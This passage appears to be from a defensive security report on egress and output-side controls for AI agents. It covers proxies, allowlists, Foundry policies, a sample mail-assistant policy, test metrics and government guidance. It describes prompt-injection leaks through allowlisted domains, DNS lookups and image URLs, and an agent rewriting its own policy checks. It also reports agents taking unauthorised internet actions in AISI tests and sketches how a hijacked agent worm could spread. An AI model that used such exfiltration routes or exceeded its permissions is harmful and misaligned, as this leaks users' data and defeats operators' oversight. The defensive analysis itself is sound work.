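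Rules for a more general agent are hard to write in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent should only be able to open that issue and comment on it. Then the user asks for a summary of the issue, which requires different permissions. The issue may turn out to depend on another one, which the agent should probably read as well. An administrator who has to set these permissions in advance will either allow too much or prevent the agent from finishing the task. Setting them is even harder on the open web, because nobody can list every safe address.

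Computation is a less convincing obstacle. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* says that output guardrails take more time and computation than input guardrails because they have to wait for the model's output and process more data. That is true of guardrails that interpret text, but one that only looks up a domain on a list takes almost no time or computation.

Input filters break tasks too. PIGuard, for instance, halved the number of ordinary tasks an agent completed. The tasks that output controls break may explain why companies don't use these controls, but not why researchers would neglect them. A useful control that nobody can yet apply without breaking the product ought to be an attractive research problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* presents it as one, and lists how to translate a user's request into enforceable rules among the main open questions.

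### Leaks that look like ordinary work

A researcher can quote an injected instruction in a report, but a leak may leave only a record of a permitted request. This is why Anthropic inspects tool results as they arrive. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes a similar point about ForcedLeak, in which the stolen data looked like normal traffic to a trusted site. The article adds that each day without an incident makes the next risky connection feel safer.

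If companies focus on the problems they can see, they would be expected to fix an output channel once someone shows that it leaks. They usually do, as the repairs to reported leaks show, but a company might also make the repair because that is the quickest way to close the report. The invisibility of other leaks is a reason to invest in preventing them, so it could have drawn attention toward outputs instead. The evidence is about what leaks look like in a log and gives little indication of how anyone set priorities.

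### Outgoing traffic on ordinary networks

Network operators faced a similar choice long before agents existed. A computer can put a false source address on the data packets it sends. Attackers use this to send requests that appear to come from a victim, so that the replies flood the victim. Under BCP 38, a recommendation from 2000, operators should drop packets with forged addresses before they leave the network.

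Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (2019), reported that at least a quarter of the networks they tested still let forged packets out, and found no measurable increase in filtering over the previous decade. They sent operators 1,877 private warnings, with no measurable effect. The usual explanation is that the operator pays for the filter and everyone else benefits. Qin (2022), in *The Incentive Consideration for Defense Against Reflection Attacks*, says that some operators therefore prefer to wait for others to act. A 2014 CircleID article had argued instead that carrying malicious traffic costs operators enough to make filtering worthwhile even for selfish ones.

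The comparison holds for agents only where the data belongs to someone else, such as a customer who has no say in the controls. A company that restricts its own agent's egress protects its own secrets, so it has no reason to wait for others. The technical problem also differs, because an operator generally knows which addresses belong to its network, whereas a company often can't predict where its agent will need to connect.

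Incentives also don't fully explain how networks filter traffic. Luckie and colleagues tested whether networks block incoming packets with source addresses forged to look internal. This filter protects the operator who installs it, yet at least two thirds of the tested networks lacked it, and operators did worse at filtering incoming packets than outgoing ones. The researchers still call misaligned incentives the more fundamental problem, but they also point to factory settings, shortages of time and knowledge, and the fact that outsiders had no way to check a network before their project.

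Company firewalls are a closer match for agents, because the owner benefits from restricting outgoing traffic. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009) found that over 80% of the firewalls it examined allowed broad outgoing mail connections, while over 45% let mail connections from outside reach more than 256 addresses. The two measures differ and the data is old, but it seems companies can be lax about outgoing traffic even when restricting it would benefit them. That fits the explanations based on cost and convenience better than the one based on free-riding.

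### The case for starting with inputs

The emphasis on inputs may also reflect good judgement. Stopping an attack before the agent acts prevents all the harm it would have done, while an egress limit prevents only harm that involves sending data out. Attackers have other goals too. In the survey by Shahriar and colleagues, 35.4% of the threat papers that state an objective include financial harm and 27.8% include deception or misinformation. An agent with perfect egress controls could still delete files, approve a false payment through the company's own bank, or give its user bad advice.

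Better training also reaches every customer who uses the model, including those who never configure a network rule, while an egress policy protects only the deployment it was written for.

Suppose that 100 injections would succeed in a year without any controls. Forty would leak data, 40 would cause harmful actions and 20 would produce bad advice. An input filter that stops half of all injections prevents 50 of these harms. An egress control that stops 90% of leaks prevents only 36, so with these numbers the filter is the better single control. Adding an action gate that stops 80% of the harmful actions raises the total prevented by output controls to 68. With all three controls, 16 harms remain, and 10 of those are bad advice.

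The argument for input controls is therefore strong against egress controls alone. It is much weaker against output-side controls as a group, because these include action gates, which can stop deletions and payments. The argument still holds for bad advice, such as a misleading summary, because the summary calls no tool for a gate to block and contains no forbidden content for a reply filter to find.

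The calculation also assumes that the filter keeps stopping half of the attacks. It may stop far fewer when attackers adapt, as Nasr and colleagues showed. Practitioners who favour output controls start from this weakness. The O'Reilly article says that companies relying on filtering for injections are "defending the wrong perimeter". It argues that detecting a malicious instruction is an open-ended problem because an attacker can disguise it in endless ways, whereas checking whether a payment exceeds a limit has a definite answer. In its example, an agent proposes to pay an invoice for $1.2 million, and ordinary software refuses because the limit is $50,000, without needing to establish whether anyone fooled the agent.

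That reasoning is sound but limited, because a definite answer can be wrong. The example's rules require a person's approval only above $10,000, so a false $9,000 invoice in the name of an approved supplier would pass. ForcedLeak, the article's main case, also fits the reasoning poorly, because the control that failed there was an allowlist on the output side. The article also asserts, without giving a count, that most corporate teams concentrate on inputs. It recommends building the gates for the most dangerous actions first, not dropping input filters.

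Whether harm can be undone also matters. According to slides for a course at UT Austin, recovery tools restore files but not privacy. A company with good backups can recover from a deletion in an afternoon, and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but nobody can recall a leaked customer list. A company that holds sensitive data and keeps good backups therefore has more reason to start with egress than a count of possible harms would suggest.

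### How well the explanations hold up

The table puts the best-supported explanations first. Several could be true at once, since they account for different parts of the pattern.

| Explanation | What it would account for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Input experiments are easier | Attack papers and benchmarks | Good, though the greater age of chatbots could produce the same pattern |
| Strict exits break tasks | Open exits in general-purpose agents | Good for products, poor for research |
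| Developers and customers control different layers | Optional or missing controls on business platforms | Moderate; Comet doesn't fit |
| Old engineering goes unpublished | More balance in products than in papers | Moderate; depends on how many companies really use it |
| Starting with inputs is good judgement | Effort on filters and training | Only plausible as a motive |
| Leaks are hard to see | Exits that get attention only after a report | Only plausible |
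| Benchmarks reward low attack success | Studies that stop measuring early | Only plausible, and probably minor |
| Others get the benefit, as with BCP 38 | Weak protection of other people's data | Poor |

The convenience explanation comes first because it addresses the best-established part of the imbalance, the one in attack research. It is also the easiest to test. If someone released a free test kit with realistic accounts and a monitored network, the number of papers on output controls should rise sharply within a year or two. If it didn't, inconvenience was probably not the main obstacle.

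## What output-side controls for agents would need

Stronger output-side controls would have to stop leaks while letting agents do their work. A common starting point is an egress proxy, a program that relays an agent's outgoing traffic and blocks whatever its rules don't allow. A proxy can't cover every channel through which data can leave or evaluate every message, so it has to be combined with other controls.

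### How an egress proxy works

Suppose an agent that handles invoices runs a script to look up a supplier.

1. The script asks to open an address on the supplier's website.
2. The sandbox passes the request to the proxy, because it has no other route to the internet. If the proxy were only a setting in the agent's software, a script could ignore it.
3. The proxy compares the destination with an allowlist.
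4. It checks which program made the request and whose account the request uses.
5. It checks the operation, such as reading a record or uploading a file.
6. It forwards the request, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides.
7. It logs the decision. The gateway sold by Aviatrix, a network security company, records the workload, the destination, the rule that applied and the time.

A simple proxy stops checking after step 3. Steps 4 and 5 are harder because most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can usually see a site's name but not the page, the account or the content. To check those, it has to decrypt the request, inspect it and encrypt it again, which works only if the sandbox trusts the proxy's certificate. The proxy then handles unencrypted passwords and documents, which makes it an attractive target.

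Even the destination check has complications. A firewall that filters by numerical address needs a current list of the addresses each service uses. Microsoft warns that large services such as GitHub change their addresses frequently, and that an outdated list breaks the agent. Filtering by name avoids this problem but can allow too much. Databricks, which runs data systems for companies, tells customers that its name filter also allows every other domain at the same address as an approved one. Unrelated websites often share an address, so approving one can also allow others.

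### Microsoft Foundry's outbound policies

Foundry's outbound policies, which Microsoft released in preview in September 2026, show what such rules look like in a product. Imam uses the example of an invoice agent that needs two services, one for payment records and one for vendor details. The developer attaches a policy to the agent's definition. In simplified form, its network rules are:

```
mode: Audit
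default action: Deny
allow finance.contoso.example
allow vendors.contoso.example
```

A destination check in the agent's own code covers only requests that go through that code, so a software library could contact another site without being checked. The outbound policy applies to the whole agent, and a reviewer can read it without reading the program.

In Audit mode, the developer sees where the agent connects. In Enforced mode, Foundry refuses any destination that no rule allows. The "Deny" in the example therefore doesn't stop any connections until someone changes the mode to Enforced. The full file is easy to misread because it also contains a "Blocking" mode that belongs to the policy's content filters.

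An audit helps the developer find destinations that the agent needs, but it can miss rare ones. If one task in 500 needs a particular site, an audit of 300 tasks has about a 55% chance of never recording it (0.998^300), and the agent would fail on that task once enforcement began. Approving a site that should be blocked is more dangerous. If an attack happens during the audit, the attacker's site appears in the record too, and a developer who approves every recorded site would allow the leak. Imam advises testing a call that the policy should refuse as well as one it should allow.

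The rules in the example specify only host names, so an agent allowed to contact the finance service can do anything its account permits there, which might include making a payment as well as checking one. Foundry also permits its own platform traffic separately, so a policy with no allowed destinations would still leave some connections open.

The June 2026 version of Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* described how to attach the same kind of policy to an agent, but the policy then screened only prompts and replies. Network rules followed three months later. That order fits the claim that developers deal with text first, but this is only one product, and Microsoft also offers a firewall mode that limits a customer's whole Foundry network to approved destinations.

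### Exits, defaults and permissions

Every channel through which an agent can send data needs a check, including those that don't resemble communication. SalesBleed sent data out through domain name lookups, and Copilot Cowork's messages leaked data through images that the user's mail or chat program loaded. A proxy can cover the lookups by approving each destination and then making the lookup itself. The image requests come from the user's program and don't pass through the proxy, so other software has to remove external images before anyone opens the message.

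Connector programs that run on a user's computer can create another gap, because the network rules of Cowork's virtual machine don't cover them. Anthropic moved these connectors out of the virtual machine, partly because they were hard to audit inside it and some needed local databases. Administrators choose which ones to allow.

Someone also has to test each exit, because a block can fail without warning. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* describes two failures on Linux. A setting meant to cut off the network let everything through, and a badly written firewall rule disrupted other users' connections.

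The controls should refuse by default, since nobody can list every site an attacker might use. They should also refuse when the policy is missing or the proxy has crashed. According to the June version of Foundry's guide, an agent ran with no content guardrail if its developer left out the policy setting.

The agent must not be able to change its own rules. *La allowlist que igual deja salir el .env* (Torassa, 2026) describes two flaws in Torassa's firewall for coding agents. An agent could rewrite the policy used to check its actions, and secrets could leak through a destination on the allowlist. Torassa fixed both in a new version, but the second flaw is the more general problem.

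In the Claude Cowork leak, too, data left through an approved domain, and Anthropic then began to treat each allowlist entry as a "capability grant". Rules therefore need to specify operations and accounts as well as domains. NemoClaw, a sandbox for agents, does part of this. According to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent* (2026), NemoClaw's rules specify the host, port, calling program, request type and path, so a rule could block file uploads to an approved service. If the agent needs to upload files, however, the proxy must also check whose account will receive them.

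The same problem arises when no data leaves. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes an agent whose permissions specified which part of a gym's booking system it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying every action to a person, an operation, a resource and a condition. When one agent delegates work to another, the second should never receive broader permissions than the first.

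### Secrets, labels and limits

An agent can't leak a password it never receives, so a proxy can hold the password and add it to approved requests while the agent works with a temporary token. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside its virtual machine and gives the machine a token with narrower permissions for each session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own login. This arrangement would have prevented the theft of cloud credentials in Anthropic's February exercise, if the agent also had no access to the original credentials file. It doesn't protect secrets in material the agent has to read, such as a login code in an inbox.

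For those secrets, the data has to keep its labels until it leaves. FIDES and CaMeL show how to track labels inside an agent, but an ordinary proxy receives only the finished request, which doesn't show whether a paragraph came from a public web page or a private message. The software that runs the agent therefore has to pass the labels to whatever makes the final decision. If a label is missing, it is safest to treat the data as both private and untrusted.

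Limits on volume and rate reduce the damage when other checks miss something. Zhang and Pei found that leakage can build up over several turns of a conversation, so a limit on each request isn't enough. The system has to track the total each agent sends during a task and the combined total from all agents with access to the same secret. Docker's *17,600 Actions* similarly recommends checking sequences and bursts of actions, because thousands of individually plausible actions can hide behaviour that has drifted away from the task. Docker sells sandboxes, but its recommendation agrees with the theory of covert channels.

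### People and visibility

Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, so an approval step is most useful when prompts are rare. Prompts also need to be easy to judge. Most people can answer "Send this text to Ben, who wasn't on the original message?", but not whether a long shell command should run. If an assistant takes 200 actions a day and three involve someone new to a conversation, asking about only those three instead of all 200 cuts prompts by 98.5%. Docker recommends letting routine, reversible actions proceed with little interruption.

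Defenders also need to see inside the isolated environment. Companies found that Cowork's virtual machine hid the agent from their security software. A proxy's log helps, but it records only what reached the proxy. To investigate a leak, staff also need to know which program made the request and what the agent had read beforehand. The agent must not be able to edit those records, and staff should receive them in time to stop the agent.

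### A policy for the mail assistant

The following policy applies these requirements to the mail assistant, which can read the user's inbox, fetch web pages and send mail. The policy is illustrative and untested.

```
GENERAL
  refuse any action that no rule below allows
  refuse everything if this policy is missing or a check fails to run
  keep passwords and this policy where the assistant cannot reach them
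  erase the assistant's context and notes after each task

LABELS
  readers(message)        = its sender and recipients
  readers(web page)       = everyone
  readers(user's request) = the user and anyone the request names
  readers(draft)          = people who may read everything
                            the assistant has read in this task
  secret(message)         = contains a login code, password or reset link
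  secret(draft)           = the assistant has read a secret message
                            in this task

READ MAIL
  allow searches and reading in the user's own mailbox
  limit: 200 messages per task

SEND MAIL (attachments count as part of the draft)
  refuse if the user's request does not name every recipient
  refuse if secret(draft)
  refuse if over 5 recipients per message or 20 messages per day
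  ask the user if any recipient is not in readers(draft)
  otherwise allow

FETCH PAGE
  allow only an exact address that the user typed
  refuse redirects to another site
  limit: 10 pages per task

SHOW OR SEND TEXT
  remove outside images
  show links as plain text, without previews

NETWORK PROXY
  mail server: mail tool only, using the user's account
  websites: page tool only, for addresses approved above
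  model service: this assistant's own account only
  look up a host name only after approving the request
  refuse all other traffic

LOG
  record the request, labels, rule, decision and time
  send each record to the security team immediately
  store records where the assistant cannot change them
```

Suppose the user makes a legitimate request: "Send Ben a summary of Ann's two messages about the budget." Ann sent both messages to the user and Ben. The assistant searches for them and reads nothing else. The policy allows the email without a confirmation prompt because the user named Ben, Ben is allowed to read both messages, and neither contains a secret. The proxy adds the mail password, sends the email from the user's account and logs the decision.

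Now suppose the harmful request comes from a stranger. The user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, which include one from the stranger asking for the login code and another containing the code. If the assistant tries to email the code to the stranger, the policy blocks the email because the user named no recipient, and the secret label would block it too. If the assistant then tries to fetch a page whose address contains the code, the policy blocks the fetch because the user never typed that address. This happens before any name lookup, so the code can't leak through the lookup either. If the assistant puts the code in an image address in its summary, the software removes the image. The user still gets the summary, though the stranger's message may have distorted it.

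The policy also blocks useful work. Suppose Ann writes, "Please send the March figures to our accountant, Dora," and the user tells the assistant, "Do what Ann asks." The policy blocks this because Dora's name came from an email, and an attacker posing as Ann could have written the same sentence. The user can get around the block by asking the assistant to send the figures to Dora, but then the user has to read Ann's email first, which the assistant was supposed to make unnecessary.

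The secret label has a similar drawback. If the user asks the agent to email Ben a summary of all the morning's messages, the policy blocks the whole email because one message contains a login code, even if the summary doesn't mention it. The agent can avoid this by searching for only the relevant messages. A less cautious policy could let an isolated model summarise the other messages, but its designers would have to show that the login code couldn't influence the result.

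Software will also miss some secrets, because a password can look like an ordinary word. The other rules would still prevent the assistant from sending the password to a stranger. If the user had asked the assistant to write to Ben, the user would see a prompt before the assistant sent him anything from a message he hadn't received. The prompt would have to show the full text and where it came from, or the user could easily approve the leak.

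### What to measure

A useful test would measure leaks and lost work together.

| Measurement | How to obtain it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exits covered | Send a harmless marked text through each known exit and count how many attempts the controls stop | An exit that nobody listed |
| Sensitive data leaked per task | Plant marked secrets in test accounts and count how much reaches the wrong person or server | Missing secrets that the agent split up or encoded |
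| Legitimate tasks blocked | Run ordinary tasks with and without the controls, and count approvals separately | Choosing tasks that suit the policy |
| Delay | Measure the extra time for typical tasks and for the slowest 5% | An average that hides long waits |
| Results under adaptive attack | Show attackers the policy and let them choose the wording, goal and destination | Fixed goals that the policy obviously forbids |

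An agent can still be exposed when controls cover most of its exits. If they cover seven of eight, the score is 88%, but an attacker can use the eighth. Testers should therefore list the exits that remain open and what could pass through each.

Finding no leaks is also weak evidence if the test is small. If a tester runs 300 independent tasks and sees no leak, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Seeing no leak in 3,000 tasks would lower that limit to about 0.1%. Neither figure would apply to attacks unlike those in the test.

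Delay needs to be measured separately for automated controls and human approvals. A proxy that adds 20 milliseconds to each of 50 requests adds one second to a task. If one task in ten also needs an approval that takes four minutes, approvals add an average of 24 seconds per task, even though nine tasks in ten don't need one.

The adaptive test should let attackers use permitted destinations, because PromptArmor got data out of Cowork that way. Testers should also insert harmful tool calls directly, as *Bounded Agents* did. Reporting attackers' success after one, 10 and 100 attempts would show whether repeated attempts help them.

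### What governments ask for

Government advice on outgoing traffic became more specific in 2026. In May, Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies recommend security controls wherever information enters or leaves an agent system, as well as tools to prevent data loss, rate limits, short-lived credentials and monitoring of an agent's internal processes.

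However, the guidance mentions "network egress" only once, in a list of actions that might need a person's approval because mistakes could do serious harm, such as system resets and deleting critical records. A web agent can make dozens of connections in one task, so approving each one would cause the fatigue that Anthropic observed. The agencies don't recommend that networks refuse connections by default. They give input filtering its own section, while the section on validating outputs is mostly about accuracy. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many mail assistants.

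Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the agencies behind the May guidance, published interim advice on 20 August after several incidents with AI models. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that the NCSC recommends refusing connections by default where possible and using allowlists or service-aware proxies for those an agent needs. The NCSC also says organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, including by cutting its network access.

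In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, recommends a strict network allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway for any access an agent needs. The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes, and to test the controls with both people and AI systems.

These practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to those that deploy such agents. The document deals with agents that act without instructions from their operator or an attacker. It treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they don't count as the main cause of the incidents it covers. The same gateway could stop a leak whether or not prompt injection caused it, but a company worried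 about hostile emails would have to adapt the advice.

More detailed US guidance for deployed agents is still in preparation. In *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, which the US government now officially calls "super intelligence". It plans separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. As of 20 October, NIST had posted a draft outline for predictive AI but none for agents.

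### Whether sandboxing is enough

Disagreement about sandboxing combines two questions: whether an agent can break out of its sandbox, and how much harm it can do without breaking out. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) endorses the view that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Better isolation and testing could reduce the risk of a breakout, but they wouldn't address the harm an agent can do from inside the sandbox.

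Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, takes up both in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). The essay discusses several cases in which AI agents got past restrictions in developers' research systems. OpenAI has since moved the training of its most advanced models offline. Willison (2026) quotes the part of the essay that matters most for everyday agents. Agents in separate sandboxes had influenced one another through a service they could all use. Green argues that because personal agents similarly share email, chat and documents, a hostile instruction could spread from one to the next like a computer worm. He notes that OpenAI has shown models passing on such instructions, but that nobody had yet seen such a worm in the wild.

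How far a worm spread would depend on how many agents each hijacked agent recruited:

new hijacked agents = messages sent × share of recipients' agents that obey and pass it on

Suppose a worm spreads through messages between agents, each hijacked agent writes to 200 people, and 1% of their agents obey the message. Each hijacked agent then recruits two more on average, and the worm grows. If a policy limits each agent to 20 messages, the average falls to 0.2 and the worm dies out. The worm can spread while every agent stays inside its sandbox, but the message limit still stops it. A stricter rule that only the user can name recipients would stop most of these messages, but an instruction could still spread inside a summary the user asked the agent to send.

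*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) gives stronger evidence that isolation isn't enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet without escaping their sandbox. The sandbox worked as designed, but it let the agents do more than their operators wanted. Because the 8% rate comes from a hacking test, it is a poor guide to how often office agents take unauthorised actions.

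In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) believes that off-the-shelf sandboxes may be sufficient for coding agents on a user's own computer, but that cybersecurity tests need a much larger system. The network boundary is one of seven layers in that system, alongside controls on actions, data protection and monitoring. akingscote also quotes an OpenAI developer who considers "just put it in a sandbox" too simple for training models at scale.

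How useful isolation is depends on how much outside contact an agent needs. An offline sandbox can work well for an agent that only analyses a stored file. A mail assistant has to reach other people, so isolation can protect the user's computer but can't determine which emails the assistant should send. CoSAI similarly distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there.

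### What these controls can't do

Detailed rules can still allow harm inside permitted systems. If the invoice agent may pay approved suppliers, an attacker might get it to pay one of them for work that was never done. An egress proxy would let the payment through because the destination, account and operation are all allowed. An action gate could compare the invoice with a purchase order, but that works only if the company keeps accurate purchase orders.

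The controls also can't reliably detect when a message to a permitted recipient contains information that person shouldn't see. Suppose the user tells the mail assistant, "Ask Maria for a better price. We can go up to 4.6 million," and the assistant includes the 4.6 million in its message to Maria. The policy allows the message because the user named Maria, which makes her a permitted reader of the request, and because the message contains no password and goes through the correct account.

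The policy could instead treat everything in the user's request as private. That would require asking the user about almost every email, because almost all of them repeat part of a request. The user could mark the price limit as private, but people won't remember to do that every time. A second model could look for details that the user probably didn't mean to share, though it would sometimes miss them and sometimes flag a price the user wanted Maria to see.
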